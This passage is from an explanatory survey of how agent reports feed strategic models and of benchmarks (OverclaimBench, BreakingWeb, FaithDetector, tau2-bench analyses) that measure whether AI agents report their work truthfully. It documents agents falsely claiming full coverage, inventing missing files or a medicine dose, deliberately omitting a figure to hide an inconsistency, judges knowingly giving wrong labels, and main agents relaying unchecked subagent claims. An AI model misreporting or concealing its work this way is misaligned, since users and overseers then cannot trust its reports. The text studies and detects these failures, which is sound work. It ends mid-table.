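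These results favour compression more than Meta-Harness does, but the summariser had an easier task: it condensed the feedback on one program, and the model could still read the program itself. In Meta-Harness, the proposer had to compare many harnesses, each with many runs. Chong and colleagues also measured only the next step, so their method would miss any benefit from details that become important several rounds later.

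### Reports that do some of the reader's work

Adding a little information can also make feedback easier to use. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) uses past traces to improve the tools that agents call, including the information the tools return. In the paper's example, a telephone-support tool returns a customer's data usage and plan limit, so the agent has to work out whether any data remains. A better version of the tool also returns the amount left.

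AT-AT (Automatic Tool Optimization from Agent Traces) gives a coding agent a set of traces with their outcomes, and the agent edits the tools in a single pass. The evaluation ran each held-out task 30 times with the old tools and 30 times with the new ones, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The success rate rose by 7.25 points on telephone-support tasks, a statistically significant gain. It rose by about 7 points on airline tasks, but that gain was not significant, even with so many repetitions. None of the harness searches above repeated its tests this thoroughly.

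Ravichandran and colleagues also tested a version that could edit the tools' descriptions but not their code, so it could not change what the tools returned. It did substantially worse on the airline and telephone tasks. But this version also left the traces out of the coding agent's opening prompt, though the agent could still open them as files. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of better tool output from the benefit of having traces in the prompt.

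The tools in this study report to an agent, not to a strategic model, but the software company could apply the same principle to the reports its agents send to the strategic model. A coding agent's report might list the tests the assignment required and the tests the agent ran. The harness could compare the two lists and add the names of any required tests that were not run, so that the strategic model would not have to notice the omission itself.

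### What a better harness can change

Much of the improvement in these studies seems to come from giving a model information it lacked or letting it use abilities it already had. The best harness in the TerminalBench-2 search runs one command before the agent starts to list the available files, programming languages, package managers and memory. This saves the agent two to four turns of looking around. With Opus 4.6, this harness passed 76.4% of tasks, and Terminus-KIRA passed 74.7%. The gain is small, and Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so some of it may not carry over to new ones.

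The changes in EnactOpt were similarly simple. In ALFWorld, the new harness showed the agent its last 50 turns instead of its last two, and included better advice on searching and on what to do when an action had no effect. Feng and colleagues caution that such gains do not show new abilities in perception or control. If the software company's agents cannot repair a certain kind of bug under any arrangement, detailed reports may help the strategic model discover this, but a new harness probably won't fix it. The company would need to use different agents or train them further.

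However, a harness can remain useful when the company changes agents. In an experiment on olympiad mathematics, Lee and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B to select a harness that retrieves similar solved problems. The harness raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which had played no part in selecting it. Ordinary keyword retrieval achieved 3.4 of those points without any search for a better harness. Still, every model improved, which suggests that the harness did not depend on one model's particular behavior.

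### When to compress a report

As in the ledger experiment, a short report works well when its writer knows what the reader will need. In the CUDA experiments, the reader had to choose the next change to one program, so errors and slow sections were obvious things to include. A strategic model deciding whether to retry a bug is in the same position, so a status, a list of failed tests and a sentence on the cause may be enough.

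Reflection is harder to prepare for, because the important question may emerge only after the strategic model compares many runs. Suppose split assignment fails on 30 bugs and the strategic model begins to suspect that long notes are the problem. If the agents' summaries do not mention how long the notes were, the model cannot recover that from the summaries, but it can check the traces.

Diagnoses like those in EnactOpt can preserve more information about the cause of a failure because the diagnostic model looks for particular problems while it still has the evidence. But they work only for problems that its designers anticipated. For example, asking whether an agent received and used information would reveal a shortened note, but it might not reveal that the company should have given the whole bug to one agent, because each decision could look reasonable on its own.

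It makes sense for the software company to send short reports to the strategic model for everyday decisions and keep the traces for reflection. If the strategic model is too weak to search long traces, a second model can diagnose them first. None of these studies gave both diagnoses and traces to the same proposer, so it is still unknown which would teach the strategic model more. The company could find out by running each version several times and testing the resulting harnesses on new kinds of bugs.

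## Benchmark tests of whether agents report their results truthfully

Short reports help a strategic model only if they are true. The harness experiments did not test whether the reports were true. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 check this by comparing agents' claims with their traces or with the final state of the system they worked on.

### Four ways a report can be wrong

Suppose the software company asks an agent to check 40 files that handle logins. The strategic model reads the report and concludes that the agent finished the job, but it did not. Any of four faults could be responsible:

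- Mistaken belief: the agent thinks it finished. It may have saved a repair, seen a confirmation and not noticed that the file stayed the same.
- Omitted gap: the agent opened 25 files and describes what it found in them, but does not mention the other 15.
- Contradicted claim: the agent writes that it read all 40 files, but its trace shows that it opened only 25.
- Deliberate concealment: the agent knows it skipped 15 files and words its report to hide this.

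Different faults can produce the same false report. An agent thatwrongly claims to have read all 40 files may have lost track, or it may want to hide that it skipped some. The final state of a system can show that a claim of success is false, but not why the agent made it. A trace of the agent's actions can reveal gaps that the report left out and claims that the actions contradict. To establish deliberate concealment, researchers also need evidence of what the agent knew and what it was trying to do.

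### How OverclaimBench compares reports with traces

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark designed to detect omitted gaps and contradicted claims. In each of its five scenarios, an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. Three scenarios involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100) and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221). The other two are checking mathematical proofs (240) and planning a software team's work from its backlog (519).

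The tasks are long but possible, since each collection fits within the context window of every proprietary model in the study and all the tools work. The prompt also asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review, which gives it an obvious place to mention any gaps.

To measure coverage, software searches the agent's tool output in the trace for lines of text that appear in only one file. A single such line is enough for the file to count as touched. Claude Opus 4.8 then reads the agent's final message and saved report, together with a list of touched and untouched files. For each incomplete review, the model decides whether the agent admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed full coverage. When the researchers ran this judgment eight times per incomplete review, all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. This shows that the judge is consistent but does not prove that its verdicts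 are correct.

Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models, running each one 20 times per scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file untouched. In these 774 incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8% of cases, did not mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The researchers count both false claims and omissions as misleading, for a total of 80.4%.

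The rate of misleading reports among incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed full coverage. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in 66%. A company that checked only for explicit false claims would wrongly conclude that Grok-4.6 was the most honest model in the study.

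In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Omissions could be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not say that it had never opened 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 told the user in one proof review that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and named 113 unread ones as the main gap.

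### What the false claims concealed

The researchers planted between one and four defects in each collection. The table shows how often the agents failed to report them.

| Review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Omitted the gap | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed full coverage | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. The false claims did not cause the agents to miss defects, but they are harmful because a user who believes them has no reason to look for the defects the agent missed.

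The reviews that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof scenario, where defects were hard to find. A strategic model that judged agents only by how many defects they reported would rate the honest reviews below the overclaiming ones. The model would also need to account for the admitted gap and assign someone to read the remaining files.

OverclaimBench probably undercounts false claims because it counts a file as touched even if the agent read only one line of it. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol read 57% of the lines but claimed to have read all 240 proofs, and the benchmark does not count this as overclaiming.

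The benchmark cannot show whether an agent lost track of its work or meant to hide a gap. Smyth and colleagues found signs of honest confusion when they gave a model a single defective proof to check. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, without noting the change. In those runs it also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described that instead of checking the one on the page.

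The choice of scenarios limits how far the rates apply. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its provider. They also chose large collections with evidence spread across many files, partly because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones. They caution against applying the rates to all agent tasks, so the software company should not assume that agents mislead this often when repairing a single bug.

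### When the main agent has to delegate

Smyth and colleagues also tested delegation, which comes closest to a strategic model's position. They told a main agent either to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents and combine the findings itself, or to do all the work alone. The scenarios and the rest of the prompts stayed the same. Six models completed 20 runs per scenario under each condition, for a total of 1,200 runs. Every main agent followed its instruction on whether to use subagents.

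The researchers combined the traces of the main agent and its subagents, so a file counted as touched if any of these agents had read a line found only in that file.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
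| Incomplete reviews that falsely claimed full coverage | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews that misled in either way | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation clearly improved the reviews. More of them were complete, which reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183. But when a review was incomplete, the main agent was less likely to disclose the gap. It did so in 12 of the 195 incomplete reviews with subagents, compared with 66 of the 342 without them.

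The next table shows how many of each model's incomplete reviews were misleading.

| Model | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 of 74 (61%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 of 28 (75%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 of 57 (65%) | 22 of 22 (100%) |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 58 of 61 (95%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70 of 75 (93%) | 64 of 64 (100%) |
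| GPT-5.6-sol | 45 of 47 (96%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |

The increase across the three Claude models was statistically significant. The GPT models rarely disclosed a gap under either condition, so their rates had little room to rise. The figure for Claude Opus 5 with subagents comes from only six reviews.

These results do not show that delegation makes a model less honest, because the incomplete reviews in the two conditions may have had different kinds of gaps. A main agent that knows it has missed some files can send a subagent to read them. Delegation may therefore have removed many of the gaps the main agent knew about and would have admitted, leaving mostly gaps it did not know about. To test this, the researchers could create the same gap in both conditions and vary whether the main agent knows about it.

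A main agent may also be unaware of a gap because a subagent did not report it. Suppose it asks a subagent to read 40 files, and the subagent reads 30 but reports reading all 40. The main agent may then tell the user in good faith that it has covered everything. Because OverclaimBench compares the final report with the combined traces, it would count this as a false claim by the main agent. When work is delegated, the benchmark therefore cannot distinguish a main agent that overclaims from one that believed a false report.

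When main agents used subagents, explicit false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3% of incomplete reviews, while omissions rose from about 20% to 44%. This change is consistent with main agents being less sure what their subagents had read, but they may also have received clear reports of a gap and failed to pass them on. Smyth and colleagues recorded the subagents' sessions, so someone could compare each subagent's report with its trace, but they scored only the main agent's report to the user. They note that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

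A strategic model needs better evidence from its subagents if they send false reports. If the subagents disclose gaps that the main agent then leaves out of its own report, the main agent needs to handle their reports better.

The undisclosed gaps also hide much of the benefit of delegation. Reviews were complete in 43% of runs without subagents and 67.5% of runs with them. Counting every review without an admitted gap as complete raises these rates to 89% and 98%, which shrinks the apparent advantage of delegation from 24.5 points to 9. The theory of noisy reports predicts this effect when false-success rates are high.

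Two runs from the main experiment, in which agents could choose whether to delegate, show how a main agent can check its subagents. In the payments review, Claude Fable 5 divided the files among six subagents and reported rechecking every serious finding against the source code. The subagents read every line, and the review found all four planted defects. In the infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 gave part of the reading to one subagent and verified the major findings, including the planted defect. Rechecking findings can catch false alarms, but it can't reveal a file that a subagent never opened. To find such files, the main agent needs a list from the trace of what each subagent read.

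### When the task cannot succeed

An agent can always finish an OverclaimBench review by reading more. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested what agents report when something prevents them from doing what the user asked. (A different Guo led the study of repeated games.) The benchmark has 200 tasks, and GPT-5 judged the results from 11 models released in 2024 and 2025.

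| Obstacle | Misleading response | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tools are broken | Does not report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Does not report the problem | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The requested file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | Does not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
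| The file to download does not exist | Does not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the download tasks, agents sometimes wrote the missing file themselves and presented it as the real one. On average, they did so in 22% of tasks without a download tool and 45% of tasks where the file did not exist. GPT-5 often wrote a replacement when the file did not exist, but it scored zero on those tasks because it consistently labelled the replacement as synthetic.

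Guo and colleagues call this behaviour upward deception, by analogy with employees who hide failures from their managers. Their definition compares the agent's final report *R* with its trace *τ*, given the user's goal *g*:

*Φ*(*R*, *g*) > *Φ*(*τ*, *g*)

*Φ* is 1 if the evidence indicates success and 0 if it indicates failure, so the condition holds when the report indicates success but the trace indicates failure. Despite its name, the condition does not require proof that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

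The benchmark detects omitted gaps and contradicted claims, and its logs provide some evidence about what the agents knew. In one case, an agent searched for the dose of a medicine, recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The agent was probably not mistaken, because it had recorded the failed search itself. This case is closer to deliberate concealment than most of the OverclaimBench evidence, but the agent may have been trying to complete the answer without considering whether it would mislead the user.

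The instructions had a large effect on whether models reported failures. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious way to report a problem. When the researchers removed this requirement for three models on the tasks with broken tools or inadequate files, unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. The software company could make the same mistake by asking its agents to choose a status from a list that does not include failure.

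Explicit instructions to report problems and avoid guessing also reduced unreported failures in the three models, but these failures still occurred in 25% to 50% of tasks. The models are old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

### False success in customer service and personal apps

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success by comparing agents' claims with the outcomes recorded by two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and software checks whether they made the right changes to a database. In AppWorld, agents write code to complete tasks in apps for things like shopping, payments and music.

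Among 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, 36% ended with a false claim of success, 44% with an admission of failure or a handover to a human, and 20% with an ambiguous message. Advani sorted the runs by searching their closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot". Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the 200 labels they checked. The false-success rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning often justified a claim of success without any check of the database.

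The rate was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telephone support. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could check for itself whether the problem remained, which may have discouraged or exposed false claims. But the benchmark has only one set of tasks like this, with 15 false successes, so another difference between the tasks could explain the lower rate.

AppWorld gives clearer evidence of what the agent claimed because the agent writes its status to a database. Agents reported success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. The rate ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. All four models in this part of the study are old.

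The 75.8% figure applies only to the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Advani excluded runs with no status, as well as two other designs that always wrote "success" when they finished, which made their status uninformative.

Even for the designs in the study, the false-success rate varied with task difficulty, from 88% on the easiest AppWorld tasks to 70% on the hardest. A company that measured the rate on easy tasks could therefore get the correction wrong when its agents moved on to harder ones.

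Advani's method identifies false claims of success, but not their cause. An agent that falsely reports issuing a refund may be mistaken or lying, and its closing message can be the same in either case.

### When the evidence misleads the agent

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents BreakingWeb, a benchmark that creates conditions that can cause mistaken beliefs. It contains 519 tasks on seven simulated websites. Each agent attempts every task once on the normal website and once on an altered version, where it can still succeed if it notices the problem and works around it. Some altered websites are slow or contain misleading records. Others return a success response without making the requested change.

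In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping website and received a false confirmation. It ended the task without opening the order to check whether its status had changed. On the normal website, it completed the same task correctly.

The alterations lowered the pass rates of six text-based agents by 22.9 percentage points on average. People's pass rate fell by 10 points on their first attempt at a smaller set of 140 tasks. Four of the six agents marked the task as complete at the end of 99% to 100% of their runs on altered websites, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

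These percentages give the share of runs marked complete that had failed, whereas the false-success rate defined earlier, *a*, is the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. Because these four agents marked almost every run as complete, their *a* was close to 1, and the 54% to 85% figures are close to their overall failure rates. The completion action therefore gave a strategic model almost no information about success. The other two agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked about half of their failed runs as complete, so their completion actions were somewhat more informative.

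Yin and colleagues classify 75% of the six agents' failures as "belief failures", where an agent marks a task as complete although a required change is missing. They do not measure belief directly, and an agent can mark a task as complete without explicitly claiming success. False confirmations make mistaken belief plausible, but the benchmark does not rule out that an agent knew it had failed and stopped anyway.

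*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) more directly measures an agent's judgment of its own work. Its benchmark, VIGIL, has 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. Agents see only camera images, receive no signal that an action worked, and must end each task with a report. The benchmark gives one score for achieving the required state and another for both achieving it and reporting it correctly.

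Two models that achieved the required state about equally often could differ widely in how often they also reported it correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 achieved the required state in 40.4% of tasks and also reported it correctly in 37.1%. InternVL3.5-38B achieved it in 39.9% but also reported it correctly in only 17.4%, often because it ran out of steps before reporting. A strategic model that counted missing reports as failures would badly underestimate how often InternVL3.5-38B succeeded.

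In some VIGIL tasks, the agent only has to report whether an object is on or off, or open or closed. GPT-5.4 gave the correct final report in 72% of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 in 46%. The agents had no unfinished work to conceal, so their wrong answers probably came from mistaken beliefs.

### Why model judges miss false successes

The company could ask another model to read each report and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested this on tau2-bench with five judge models and several prompts. The judges read the runs and scored how likely each was to be a false success. Advani calculated the probability that a judge would give a random false success a higher score than a random real success, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

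The highest score for any combination of judge and prompt was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message included. Giving it the full task specification did not raise its best score.

A likely reason is that the closing message of a false success looks much like that of a real one. Three of the judges rated runs with confident claims of completion 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to success, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs where the agent admitted failure. Some of this difference is reasonable, because an admission is good evidence of failure. But a judge that relies on the wording of a claim will also rate a failed run as a success when the agent confidently claims it succeeded. A strategic model that reads its agents' reports without checking them could make the same mistake.

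Judging was easier in OverclaimBench because the judge only had to compare the agent's report with a software-generated record of which files the agent had touched.

On AppWorld, the best judge in Advani's test scored just 0.54, but this result is hard to interpret. The test contained only failed runs, half with a claim of success and half with an admission of failure. A judge that correctly rejected every run could rate both halves alike and also score near 0.5.

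Judges can also knowingly give wrong answers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) describes simulations in which models grading other models' transcripts sometimes gave labels they had recognised as wrong. The researchers had, however, searched for scenarios that would produce such failures.

### Simple classifiers

Advani found that much simpler classifiers detected false success on tau2-bench better than the judges did. They look for words and word pairs that are more common in false successes than in real ones. On tasks outside their training data, the classifiers scored 0.83 to 0.85 on the same measure.

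If people could review only 10% of the runs, one classifier would lead them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. The classifier took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for the judge.

The classifier may have merely learned the phrases that Advani used to label the runs, although removing the 30 most important of these phrases barely changed its score, and a classifier trained without the closing messages did almost as well. The classifiers did worse on a new kind of task, scoring only 0.66 to 0.70 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new kind of task raised one classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83.

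The classifier scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but this score appears to measure how well it separates false successes from admitted failures, which the agent's own status already does. That makes the score less useful to a company, which needs to find the failures among runs that all claim success.

A classifier could help the software company choose which claimed fixes to test first. It would need examples from the company's own agents, labeled with the official test results, and new examples whenever the agents' wording changed. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the classifier and the judges changed their verdicts in about 20% to 25% of cases.

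## Reports and reflection in deployed agent systems

Benchmark designers sometimes choose tasks because agents are likely to misreport the results. Records of people using agents for their own work can show which false reports occur in practice and what happens afterward. But these records have no control group, the people who share them may not be typical, and a company that publishes records of its own models decides what to include.

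*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, illustrates the selection problem. Of the 24 incidents from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic's models may not misbehave more than others, since a company that describes its incidents in detail will appear more often. No agent in the 44 cases effectively erased evidence from its logs, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on traces, but an incident with erased evidence would also be less likely to reach the catalogue.

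### What developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of records, covering 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects that developers had made public. Some developers used agents inside a code editor. Others used them from the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger pieces of work.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 search each session for episodes of misalignment, meaning breakdowns that show up in the conversation because the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did. Faults that the developer silently repairs or never notices are not counted. In a second pass, the model discarded candidates that the conversation did not support and kept 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

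Inaccurate self-reporting, where the agent misstates the status of its own work, appears in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. This is a share of visible breakdowns, not of all sessions or reports.

In one episode, a developer asked an agent to recheck every part of "task 211" and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column to store it.

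Agents rarely corrected such problems unprompted. Across all kinds of misalignment, only 1,504 episodes had a visible resolution. The agent corrected itself without an objection in 45 of these, and after the developer pushed back in 91.49%. A strategic model that takes the developer's place would have to raise those objections itself. It would also struggle to learn from the conversation alone, since GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause of about half of the self-reporting episodes.

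Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of episodes, but the number of episodes per developer message fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. The growing share may also reflect the larger number of command-line sessions in later months, since self-reporting problems make up 26.66% of command-line episodes and 20.36% of editor episodes. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, neither increase was statistically significant.

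In almost 5,000 of the discarded candidates, GPT-5.4 had faulted an agent for not doing something that the agent might have done outside the recorded conversation. A strategic model that sees only part of a trace could make the same mistake and then write a lesson about a failure that didn't happen.

### What the false claims were about

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined some of these episodes more closely in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' self-reporting annotations and traced them to SWE-chat, a collection of command-line sessions within the larger dataset. The two studies are therefore not independent evidence of what developers complain about.

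The researchers kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They compared each claim with the request, the agent's commands and the outputs it had received. They used later checks only if these were made on the same version of the work under the same conditions. They could not settle 56 of the 395 claims from the records. Two of the researchers independently classified the remaining 339.

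| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent announces that a change is finished when part of the page still has the old controls |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent counts 14 unfinished to-do items when there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presents a possible cause of a fault as established |
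| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent calls a new release healthy because of a check on the previous one |

A few claims belong to more than one category. In the overstated success category, 110 claims overstated how complete the work was, 71 promised behaviour under conditions the code did not handle, and 56 treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked.

In one case, an agent overstated what it had completed when it was asked to update a pull request, which is a proposed change waiting to be merged. The agent merged the latest changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the main copy of the project, and the pull request took its code from the contributor's own copy, so the pull request was not updated.

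The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent changed the name of the branch it was uploading to, which made no difference, and eventually found that it had been using the wrong copy of the project. It uploaded the work to the right one and confirmed that the pull request now contained the change and could be merged cleanly.

Each step behind the first report really happened, and the tests passed. If the software company's strategic model had relied on those tests, it would have recorded a success and perhaps kept the run as an example to imitate. The tests were an outcome signal for the code, but the model also needed evidence that the repair had reached the right place.

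Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the test's conditions along with its result, and listed startup in the real program as unchecked.

After a challenge, the problem took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These figures don't show how much extra time and how many extra messages the false report caused, since the agent would have had to finish the missing work anyway. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar failures that agents had reported truthfully.

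### How often ordinary reports contain false claims

Users miss some false claims, so their complaints cannot show how common such claims are. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions, which gave them 435 work reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgments. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57.

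This is the better estimate for everyday work because it does not depend on anyone having objected, and the tasks, unlike those in OverclaimBench, were not chosen to provoke overclaiming. It may be too low, since the total includes reports with claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the records. The sessions also came from developers who agreed to share them, and the rate in private company projects could differ.

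Yang and colleagues counted any false claim toward the 37%, including a wrong number in a report on work that succeeded, and they did not sort the tasks into successes and failures. The software company should therefore not use 37% as its false-success rate *a*, which covers only failed tasks.

The researchers also built FaithDetector with GPT-6 Astra. The detector picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the trace and returns a verdict with evidence. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked it directly whether the report contained unfaithful claims. The published rates imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful.

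| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims detected | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

These results look much better than those of Advani's model judges, though the tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison. FaithDetector's task was also easier, because it checked one claim at a time, while the earlier judges gave a whole run a single score.

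Yang and colleagues caution that their own annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is. The detector also raised some needless alarms. It flagged one agent's claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, although that kind of installation normally creates it. If a strategic model acted on every such alarm, its agents would spend time confirming claims there was no reason to doubt.

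### When a main agent passes claims on

Most of these reports went from an agent to a person, but in one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a report passed through another agent first. The main agent was investigating why an audio application was playing silence, and it delegated part of the work. The agent given that part suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound. In its final report, the main agent stated as fact that this component carried no audio and caused the silence, although nothing in the records had isolated it as the cause.

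Here, the lower-level report was suitably cautious, but the main agent removed the caution. A strategic model that stored the final version as a lesson might avoid a good component from then on.

Neither study measured how often this happens. Tang and colleagues merged subagents' output into the main agent's turns, so an inaccurate report could have come from either the main agent or a subagent. Yang and colleagues left the spread of false claims through subagents' summaries to future work.

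Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review of its alignment section by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. The company asked Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft of the section with internal discussions of Opus 5. Mythos 5 could search many of Anthropic's internal chat channels and use its own subagents. It wrote that the draft was honest overall but left out how Opus 5 behaves when directing other agents. It added that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

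Anthropic printed the review, called it broadly reasonable and said that it plans to analyse settings with several agents. The company had little to gain from publishing this criticism of its own model, so the behaviour probably occurs. But the review gives no rate and does not describe the measurements, so readers outside the company cannot tell from it how often Opus 5 relays unchecked claims or how many of those claims are false.

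The same document reports that Anthropic, when monitoring internal use, found seriously misleading accounts of how the model had reached an answer in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. In one, Opus 5 calculated 3,300 for a multiple-choice question, but this was not among the options, so it guessed which answer the question's author wanted and chose about 3,600. It decided in its private reasoning to leave out a total that would have exposed the inconsistency, then presented the chosen figure as the result of the calculation.

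This case is better evidence of deliberate concealment than a false report alone, because the reasoning records the decision to omit the figure. Anthropic discovered the omission only because it could read that reasoning. A strategic model that received only the answer and the tidy calculation would have had no reason to suspect anything.

The 0.01% is consistent with the 37% in Yang and colleagues' sample. Anthropic counted only cases at least as severe as this example, among all monitored completions, and an automated monitor can miss false claims that look plausible. Yang and colleagues counted every claim they could show to be false in reports on finished work. People who tried Opus 5 before its release also complained that it made overconfident, unsupported claims and later withdrew them, but Anthropic gives no rate for these complaints.

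False reports may be becoming less common in newer models. Anthropic says that in its own automated tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than the company's previous models to falsely claim that it had completed a task. Confirming this improvement would require records of real use.

### Using past sessions to improve later ones

Companies already review agents' records on a large scale. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 summarise about 1.5 million of Opus 5's training episodes and then search the summaries for recurring or unusual behaviour. Various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims directly. The reviewers found cases where Opus 5 claimed to have done reasoning or checks that did not appear in its trace, and others where it invented the output of commands.

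The review worked like a strategic model that reads short reports on everything and opens only a few traces. This method works well for problems that leave some sign in the summaries, but 400 transcripts are too few to show how many rare problems the summaries missed. The lessons went to people at Anthropic, who use such findings to decide what to watch for after a model is deployed. The review did not test whether a model could use the lessons to assign work better.

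Tang and colleagues propose running their search for misalignment continuously on live sessions, so that developers and the teams who build models and harnesses can act on the results. They describe the /insights command in Anthropic's Claude Code as an early step toward this, but they do not test it.

Their data do suggest a way to measure whether such reviews help. When a session contained at least one misalignment episode, the next session on the same project also contained one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. The same kinds of problem also tended to recur. Agents that fail to carry corrections from one session to the next would produce this pattern, but so would difficult projects or developers who object more readily. The software company could separate these explanations by turning on reflection for a random half of its projects and comparing how often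 the same problem returns in each half.

### A simulated company that receives market results

A simulation makes such comparisons easier, because researchers can start two runs from the same position. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online retailer whose staff, including the chief executive, are agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each simulated week, the agents read the business data, message one another and propose actions such as price changes. The chief executive approves or rejects the proposals, and the approved ones take effect the following week.

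In the simulated market, advertising looks worse at first than it is. New products rank low in search results because they have few past sales. Advertising can bring the sales that raise their ranking, but the benefit takes time. In a test of the simulator, each extra dollar of advertising returned only 53 cents within the period observed.

In one run, the researchers told the chief executive and the heads of advertising and finance to accept early losses so they could learn about the market. They gave no such guidance in the other run. The table shows the results after 26 weeks.

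| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
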